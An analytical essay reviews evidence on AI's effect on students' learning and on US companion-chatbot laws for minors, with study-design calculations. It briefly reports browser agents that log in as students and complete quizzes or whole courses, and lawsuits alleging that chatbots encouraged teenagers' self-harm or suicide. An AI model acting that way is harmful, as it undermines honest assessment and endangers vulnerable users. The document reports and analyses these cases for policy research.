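The supervised result has a p-value of 0.037 and rests on 6,698 answers to 66 questions over 22 quarters, or fewer than five answers per question per quarter. Rismanchian and colleagues also shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" at random 1,000 times to see how often chance alone produced an effect as large. The p-value was 0.056 when they shuffled all the questions together and 0.027 when they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty. For a model in which knowledge drops once and then stays level, instead of declining steadily, the published estimate and standard error imply a p-value of about 0.06. All these analyses point to a loss, but the p-values are close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and the true loss could be very small.

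These answers also start only in the third quarter of 2020, so the whole period before ChatGPT falls in the pandemic or its aftermath. Rismanchian and colleagues report no change at four made-up release dates, in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021. The first two dates precede these answers, so here both can only test for the same steady trend.

Rismanchian and colleagues describe the contrast between supervised and unsupervised answers as "inconsistent with any platform, cohort, or curriculum explanation". That is too strong, because the supervised and unsupervised results could have different causes. Students who use AI during an unsupervised test will get more word problems right, whatever they have learned. AI-assisted practice is only one possible explanation for the decline under supervision. FutureEd argues that a general decline in mathematics would have lowered scores on graph problems as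 well. That is true, but word problems also test reading. If new students read less well than those of a few years earlier, their scores on word problems would fall, while their scores on graph problems might not. However, weaker readers would probably also take longer over word problems, and supervised students did not, which is some evidence against this explanation.

The researchers acknowledge two limits. No one recorded whether a particular student used AI. The learning data and the placement data also come from different populations of students, so the researchers cannot show that the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later got answers wrong.

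Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, the publisher that owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there. They recommend setting more problems that AI cannot easily do, and McGraw Hill (2025) has advertised a "digital graphing tool" in its ALEKS calculus course. But the company gains little from the finding that students can bypass much of its platform, and the paper reports unfavourable checks such as the 0.056. Independent researchers would still need the data to verify the results, and the authors offer it on request.

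### Graph problems are losing their protection

The study's comparison works only if students can't use AI on graph problems, or at least find them much harder to hand over. If AI speeds up both kinds of problem, the equation measures only the difference between the two effects. Suppose AI cut time on word problems by 40% and on graph problems by 20%. The ratio of word-problem time to graph-problem time would fall to 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75 of its old level, and the study would report a 25% fall. If AI cut both times by 40%, the study would report no effect.

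This was probably a minor problem during the study. Chatbots could read screenshots for much of the period, but a student still had to redraw the answer in ALEKS. Rismanchian and colleagues found that the time students spent on graph problems stayed stable. Programs that can operate a web page for the student came too late to matter much. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) dates the announcement of Perplexity's Comet browser to July 2025 and the launch of OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas to October, a month after the learning data end.

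A study that started now could not rely on the same comparison. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) describes agents that look at the image of a page and decide where to click or type, which is roughly what a graph problem requires. The paper also reports that Chrome and Edge, two ordinary browsers, are gaining agent features. Teachers have already seen such agents used in Canvas, a widely used coursework website. CVC's *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) relays reports from California's community colleges of agents that log in as the student and complete quizzes and assignments. Scapin (2026), in *Agentic AI Can Complete Whole Courses for Students. Now What?*, describes an agent called Einstein that can finish an entire online course.

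None of these sources tested agents on an ALEKS graph problem, so agents may still be unable to use some of its tools. Researchers could find out by having current agents attempt a sample of the problems every quarter and dropping those the agents can solve. They might soon have few problems left, much as researchers who want people without AI are running out of volunteers. Rismanchian and colleagues call the boundary between the two kinds of problem "a moving target".

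### Courses with more and less unsupervised work

Supervised exams should remain useful as a comparison for longer, because they depend on what students may use in the room, not on what AI can do. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) uses them to compare whole courses at a public university in the American Midwest. Its main analysis covers 122,663 students and 1,391 courses from autumn 2016 to autumn 2025.

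The researchers scored each course from 0 to 1 by the share of the final grade that came from work done out of the instructor's sight, such as homework, essays and take-home exams. A language model extracted these shares from syllabuses, and the researchers checked its results against human readings of 525 syllabuses. They used each course's 2019 syllabus so that a course would not change groups if its instructor changed the assessment in response to ChatGPT. If students were handing in AI's work, grades should have risen most in courses that scored near 1.

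The pandemic complicates the choice of a "before" period, because teaching moved online in 2020 and assessment had not fully returned to normal when ChatGPT appeared. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues therefore made two estimates, one using 2016 to 2019 as the baseline, which is right if the pandemic's effects had faded by 2023, and one using 2020 to 2022, which is right if they had lasted. The table shows the estimated change for a course with only unsupervised work, compared with a course that had none. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

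| Outcome | Pandemic effects faded | Pandemic effects lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade (0 to 4) | +0.01 | +0.07* |
| Share of students with an A | +10.7 points* | +3.0 points |
| "Advanced my understanding" (1 to 5) | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Interest in the subject (1 to 5) | +0.15* | −0.04 |
| Workload compared with other courses (1 to 5) | −0.27* | −0.03 |

No outcome in the table changed significantly under both assumptions. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found no robust evidence of higher grades or lower satisfaction, and they conclude that a grade increase of more than 0.11 points is unlikely. For comparison, the step from a B to a B+ is 0.3 points. Satisfaction was measured with ordinary course evaluations, which did not ask students directly how satisfied they were.

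The limit of 0.11 assumes that grades in the two kinds of course would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT. The researchers calculated that their checks had only a 50% chance of detecting a steady drift large enough to bias the result by 0.12 points. If the courses drifted apart after ChatGPT by as much as they ever had before the pandemic, the effect could be anything from −0.53 to +0.58.

Two earlier studies reported higher grades. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) compared 319 courses at a Texas university by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of their work was writing or coding. With full exposure, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points and average grades rose by 0.12. The increases were larger where homework counted for more, as one would expect if students were using AI to do it. *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications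 for Worker Productivity* (Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd) found that grades rose at an Israeli university, especially among weaker students. The conclusions differ more than the estimates, since neither Midwestern estimate for average grades is statistically distinguishable from Chirikov's 0.12.

Grades could have stayed the same even if students learned less. Instructors may have marked harder or graded on a curve, and courses with mostly unsupervised work already averaged 3.6 out of 4 before the pandemic, which left little room for a rise. In the ALEKS data, unsupervised answers improved while supervised ones got worse. The university study could not have detected this pattern because it has no supervised test of the same material in each course. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found no sign that the link between grades and college entrance test scores had weakened more in exposed courses.

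### The effect of having AI within reach

Both designs estimate the average change after AI became available, across students who used it constantly, occasionally or never. As with Italy's ban, an average that includes non-users understates the effect on users.

Suppose the ALEKS result is right and correct answers under supervision fell from 80% to 75%. If half the students used AI for practice, and this didn't affect the others, the users lost 10 points on average. If only one in ten did, they lost 50. We can't tell from the ALEKS records which case is true. A college deciding whether to supervise its placement test can still use the overall figure, because it has to deal with all its students, but a student who wants to know whether asking a chatbot for hints will do harm learns little from it.

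Comparing tasks also cancels out any effect that AI has on all of them. If always having a chatbot to ask makes students less patient with word and graph problems alike, t(q) absorbs the change and β stays at zero. The same would happen if pasting word problems into a chatbot made students worse at graph problems.

For the same reason, the method is of little use for studying loneliness or mood. A student has separate marks for word problems and graph problems but only one level of loneliness, so there is no part unaffected by AI to use as a comparison. Course evaluations come closest, because students rate each course separately, but a student whom chatbots had made unhappier in general might rate all their courses lower, and comparing the courses would then miss the effect.

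## Companion chatbot rules for minors: deciding without a clean comparison

Comparing tasks can't show whether companion chatbots harm teenagers' moods, but American legislators have had to set rules anyway. Between October 2025 and October 2026, California enacted two laws on companion chatbots, New York enacted one, and Character.AI closed its main product to minors. Neither the legislators nor the company could draw on a trial in children, because researchers do not seem to have run one.

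### From SB 243 to Adam's Law

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, which probably includes ChatGPT as well as Replika. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material, and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours (LegiScan, *Bill Text*).

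The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing, presents the case for the bill. It describes three incidents from lawsuits and news reports. A 14-year-old in Florida and a man in Belgium killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots, and a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old in Texas to harm himself. It also cites press reports of delusions, surveys of users, and a test in which a chatbot urged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine.

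One of the surveys, of 1,000 ChatGPT users, found that the few who used it as a companion were lonelier and socialised less. This seems to be the OpenAI and MIT trial, which had 981 participants. If so, the staff left out the randomised comparisons, which showed no significant difference, and kept a correlation that participants' own choices could explain. The staff also report that the average Character.AI user spends around two hours a day on the site, so a reminder after three hours of continuous chat will rarely reach that user.

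The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began by asking companies for evidence. In September 2025 it sent letters to several social media and AI companies, asking what steps, if any, they had taken to evaluate the safety of their chatbots as companions and to limit harm to children and teenagers (Ortutay, 2025, *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*). An earlier FTC study of this kind took almost four years, from similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 to a published report in September 2024.

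Character.AI decided to restrict minors' use of its chatbots before a regulator required it to. Fortune (2025) reported on 29 October 2025 that the company would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, and until then would limit them to two hours a day at first and less later. Several lawsuits had accused it of endangering children. In the announcement, which K-12 Dive quotes, the company cited news reports and regulators' questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Those questions concern the effect of using the product at all, which tests of a content filter can't measure.

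The closure could have been a good natural experiment, because 17-year-olds lost open-ended chat on a date announced in advance while 18-year-olds kept it. Researchers could have surveyed both groups in the four weeks before the deadline and compared how their loneliness changed afterwards, but no such study seems to have appeared. It would have had to account for 17-year-olds who passed as adults, since Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages.

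California went further on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119. The law, known as Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). As Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*, operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the children's protections. Most duties start on 1 July 2027. Children's accounts will then have no memory of earlier conversations, no push notifications, and limits of one hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest in a child or encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support.

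The evidence had grown by then, but it was mostly of the same kinds. *SB 1119* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists eight cases in which people blamed a chatbot for contributing to harm, four of them suicides. It also quotes a letter from 42 state attorneys general, surveys of teenagers, and a report of a psychiatrist who had treated 15 patients with psychosis linked to chatbots. It cites one experiment, published in *Science*, in which a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. It cites no study of a one-hour or two-hour limit.

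On 28 October 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law that forbids 12 broad categories of chatbot behaviour towards minors, such as pretending to be human or encouraging self-harm. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. At the signing, Hochul shared a letter from a mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after prolonged use of a chatbot (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Common Sense Media, the advocacy group that backed the bill, argued for it in *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), citing survey figures, its own product tests, four named cases, lawsuits, testimony and polls of voters, but no trials.

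LaCasse counts 12 states that have passed some form of chatbot safety law. Congress has not agreed on one. In June 2026 the House passed a children's online safety package 267 to 117, but without the duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). On 5 August a Senate committee unanimously sent its own Kids Online Safety Act to the floor (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the committee advanced four proposals that day, covering chatbots as well as addictive design. The two chambers do not seem to have settled their differences since.

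### Which rules need a comparison

Some of these rules can be justified without a control group. If a chatbot discourages a suicidal teenager from talking to their parents, the transcript is enough to show its safeguards failed, and product tests can show how often they fail. Legislators can forbid such replies without knowing what would have happened to the teenager without the chatbot.

The same transcript can't show that the teenager would have survived without the chatbot. Lawsuits also cover only cases that went wrong, so they leave out any teenager whom a chatbot persuaded to call a helpline.

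Time limits and bans on open-ended chat mostly prevent conversations that are not harmful in themselves. Whether a two-hour limit helps therefore depends on what children do instead and how they would have felt if they had kept chatting.

The final text of Adam's Law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), covers harms "caused by the child's use of a companion chatbot". Before releasing a chatbot, operators must assess the risk of these harms and summarise any evaluations of them. But the law sets no standard for establishing cause and does not require a comparison group. Auditors must document how operators tested their safeguards, and an operator could presumably satisfy the auditors by checking its chatbot's replies to simulated children.

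By 2028 operators must also test whether representative samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features, but they need not test whether children who use those features are better off. The June version of the bill would have given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data for academic study, but legislators removed that provision before passing the law.

### OpenAI's weekly figures

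In its 2026 analysis, the Assembly committee describes preliminary statistics on chatbots and psychosis as "trending in a troubling direction". These include OpenAI's estimate that roughly 560,000 weekly users may show signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania. That estimate, published in October 2025, is a single figure, so it can't show a trend. It amounts to 0.07% of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million, showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week.

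To find out whether ChatGPT raises the risk of suicide, researchers would need to know how many of the same people would show such signs in a week without it. The first column below is invented:

| Share without ChatGPT | Share with ChatGPT | What ChatGPT would be doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 0.15% | Adding 400,000 people a week |
| 0.15% | 0.15% | Making no difference |
| 0.20% | 0.15% | Sparing 400,000 people a week |

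OpenAI's estimate is compatible with all three rows. Knowing the rate among non-users would not show which row is correct, because people in distress may seek out a chatbot. General population surveys aren't a good substitute either, because they usually ask about the past year rather than the past week, and people may tell a chatbot things they would not tell an interviewer, or the reverse.

Errors in detection matter a great deal when the signs are so rare. Suppose that 0.02% of users have symptoms of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that OpenAI's methods correctly flag 90% of them but also flag 0.05% of everyone else. The total flagged would be

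0.9 × 0.02% + 0.05% ≈ 0.07%

This matches the published figure, but nearly three quarters of the people flagged would not have the symptoms. The true number would be 160,000 a week instead of 560,000. It could also be higher than 560,000 if many people hide their symptoms.

The figures show that a very large number of people in distress probably talk to ChatGPT, which is reason enough to care how it answers them.

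The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by more than 100 experts, describes the evidence on the psychological effects of AI companions as mixed. It notes that a small share of users show increasing loneliness and less social contact. This finding has the same weakness as OpenAI's percentages, since some of those users might have been withdrawing from others anyway.

### Adults for a month, children for years

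A legislator needs to know the average of

Y(rule) − Y(no rule)

among the children whom the rule covers. Neither term involves a life without chatbots, because children will still have access to some of them under almost any rule. So the lack of a no-exposure control matters less here than it does to a parent wondering whether to allow a first chatbot. The trouble is that most trials have tested something other than the rule, on someone other than the children:

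| Rule for minors | What a legislator needs to know | Nearest trial |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of two hours a day | What happens to teenagers who would otherwise chat for longer | OpenAI and MIT: adults, who chose their own minutes |
| No encouragement of emotional reliance | Whether a less friendly chatbot is better for children over several years | Kirk and colleagues: British adults for a month, with no difference in emotional health |
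| No open-ended chat on one site | What teenagers do instead | Zhao and colleagues: adults who gave up all AI assistants for two weeks |
| Referral to a crisis line | Whether suicidal children get help | None, since the main therapy trials excluded people in crisis |

Results for adults may not carry over to teenagers, and could understate either the harm or the benefit. Teenagers are still learning how to make friends, so they might lose more than adults if chatbots led them to practise less. A shy teenager might also gain more than an adult from rehearsing a difficult conversation with a chatbot.

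Many rules affect only a few heavy users. Suppose a two-hour daily limit affects the 5% of teenage users who would otherwise exceed it, and lowers their loneliness by 0.20 SD. Average loneliness among all teenage users would fall by 0.01 SD. A study would need about 157,000 people in each group to detect that change. A study of heavy users alone could be far smaller, but it would have to identify them before the limit started.

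Suicide is harder still to study. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide in a year without companion chatbots, and 20 in every 100,000 with them. With those two rates as p₁ and p₂, a year-long trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about

n = 2.8² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

teenagers in each group, or 235,000. No ethics committee would approve a trial that waited for such deaths. A trial of a few hundred adults that finds no average effect on loneliness is therefore almost no evidence about the harm that prompted these laws, in either direction.

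### The case for acting and the case for waiting

Supporters of the laws point to the severity of the harm. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill in the state Assembly, argued that legislators had to regulate chatbots to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote both California laws, says in his office's *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature* that the state has seen the consequences of inaction on social media and should not repeat the mistake.

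According to the Assembly committee's 2025 analysis, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already try to detect suicidal thoughts and direct users to crisis services. Requiring every company to do so also has little downside, even if it seldom saves a life. A ban has a bigger downside because it takes the chatbot away from children it helps as well as from those it harms.

Delay also makes a control group harder to find, because each year there will probably be fewer teenagers who have never used an AI companion. In 2025 nearly three quarters said they had, according to Common Sense Media. This is a reason to start measuring soon, but not to pass a particular rule. A law that applies to every child from the same day also removes the comparison between children who are covered and children who aren't.

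In 2025, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill, writing that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. A ban would take away whatever benefits teenagers get from them, and the committee's 2026 analysis mentions comfort, constant availability and company during periods of stress or loss.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, wants narrower rules. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) recommends parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, and says that many bills copy ineffective measures from social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. The trade group CCIA asked for a veto of the New York bill, arguing that its definitions are vague and subjective (Sepe, 2026, *CCIA Veto Request on NY S 9051 A 10379*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation,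 a digital rights group, opposes the federal CHATBOT Act, arguing that it would impose one parenting model on every family (Mullin, 2026, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*).

Padilla thinks legislators acted too late on social media, while Ambrose thinks they chose the wrong rules. The experiments on leaving Facebook and Instagram don't settle this disagreement. They found small average benefits for adults and did not test age checks or any other rule for children.

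TechNet, another trade group, told the committee that there was "no empirical record" of whether SB 243 was working. That was true, since the law was six months old and its annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention do not begin until July 2027. But waiting would not have produced much evidence. An early version of the bill would have required operators to report how often users expressed suicidal thoughts, but that count can rise because more people are in distress, more people use chatbots, or detection has improved.

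Restrictions might also push children towards worse products. Suppose a well-known companion app makes its teenage users 0.05 SD lonelier, and a less careful competitor makes them 0.15 SD lonelier. If a ban on the first app leads 40% of them to switch and the rest to stop, the average harm rises from 0.05 to 0.06 SD (0.4 × 0.15). The ban reduces average harm only if fewer than a third switch. Nobody outside Character.AI seems to know how many of its teenage users switched, or to what.

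### Introducing a rule so that someone can measure it

Legislators can introduce a rule and learn its effects at the same time by phasing it in. Everyone eventually gets the rule, but who gets it first is random. California could have started the two-hour limit on 1 July 2027 for children born on odd dates and on 1 January 2028 for the others. For six months, the second group would have been a fair control group for the first. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 6,300 children in each group, which is a large sample for a university but a small one for a company with millions of users.

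Friends born on different dates would still influence each other. Phasing in the rule by school district would reduce this spillover, but the study would need many more children for the same precision. A random delay is also easier to defend for a time limit, whose effect is unknown, than for a crisis referral, which most experts would want every child to have.

New York's law starts on 1 January 2027, and most of California's duties start six months later. Researchers could use this unplanned gap to compare how teenagers' loneliness changes in the two states, but they would have to collect a baseline before New York's law starts. Companies may also adopt one set of rules nationwide, which would remove the difference between the states.

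In a second accident in California, the text of Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special rules for known minors without postponing the deletion, so the state appears not to require three-hour break reminders for them between January and July 2027. Few companies are likely to switch the reminders off for those months, but if one did, researchers could see whether children chatted for longer.

A company can randomise more easily than a state can. When it introduces a feature, such as memory of past conversations, it could withhold it from a random tenth of teenage accounts for three months and survey both groups. The comparison would show whether memory does harm, which is the question behind the Californian default. It could not show what chatbots do to teenagers overall, because both groups would still have the chatbot.

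The company's own records show how long teenagers chat but not how they feel, so such a study would also need surveys that both groups answer at similar rates. It would need parents' permission, given the limits on research with minors. The company would also have to commit in advance to publishing the results, because otherwise outsiders would see only the features that passed.

Randomised encouragement works where researchers can't tell people whether to use a chatbot. They choose at random who receives a nudge, such as a free subscription, and leave the decision to each person. Suppose that 40% of people use a companion chatbot without the nudge and 60% with it, and that the encouraged group ends up 0.02 SD lonelier. About 40% would have used one anyway and 40% would not have used one in either case, so the nudge changed nothing for them. The whole difference must come from the 20% whom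 it moved, and the average effect on them is

0.02 ÷ 0.20 = 0.10 SD

This calculation assumes that the nudge leads nobody to do the opposite of what it encourages, and that it affects loneliness only by changing chatbot use. If a message about AI friends by itself made recipients feel 0.01 SD lonelier, dividing by 0.20 would turn that into 0.05 SD of apparent harm from chatbots.

The method also needs large samples. Detecting a difference of 0.02 SD takes about 39,000 people in each group. If everyone did as they were told, the effect would be 0.10 SD, and 1,600 people in each group would be enough. The 0.10 SD also applies only to people who change their use when nudged. It doesn't cover the heaviest users, who would use a chatbot anyway and who worry legislators most.

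Few parents would want a researcher to encourage their child to use a companion chatbot, but researchers can encourage limits instead. Adam's Law requires operators to promote parental controls with reminders and tutorials. An operator could choose at random which parents get a reminder first, then compare their children with the other parents' children. In California, though, the strict settings will already be on. Some parents who discover the controls will loosen them and others will block access altogether, which breaks the assumption that reminders move all families in the same direction. The experiment would work better in a state where the limits are off until a parent sets them.

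As of early December 2026, no regulator or company seems to have built any of these designs into a rule for minors. OpenAI has taken part in a randomised trial and published the results, but that trial included only adults. The FTC's questions might still bring unpublished evaluations to light. New York's attorney general is setting up a portal for complaints about unsafe chatbots, and California's must create a similar system by 2028. These systems will collect reports of harm but won't record how children who don't use the chatbots are doing.
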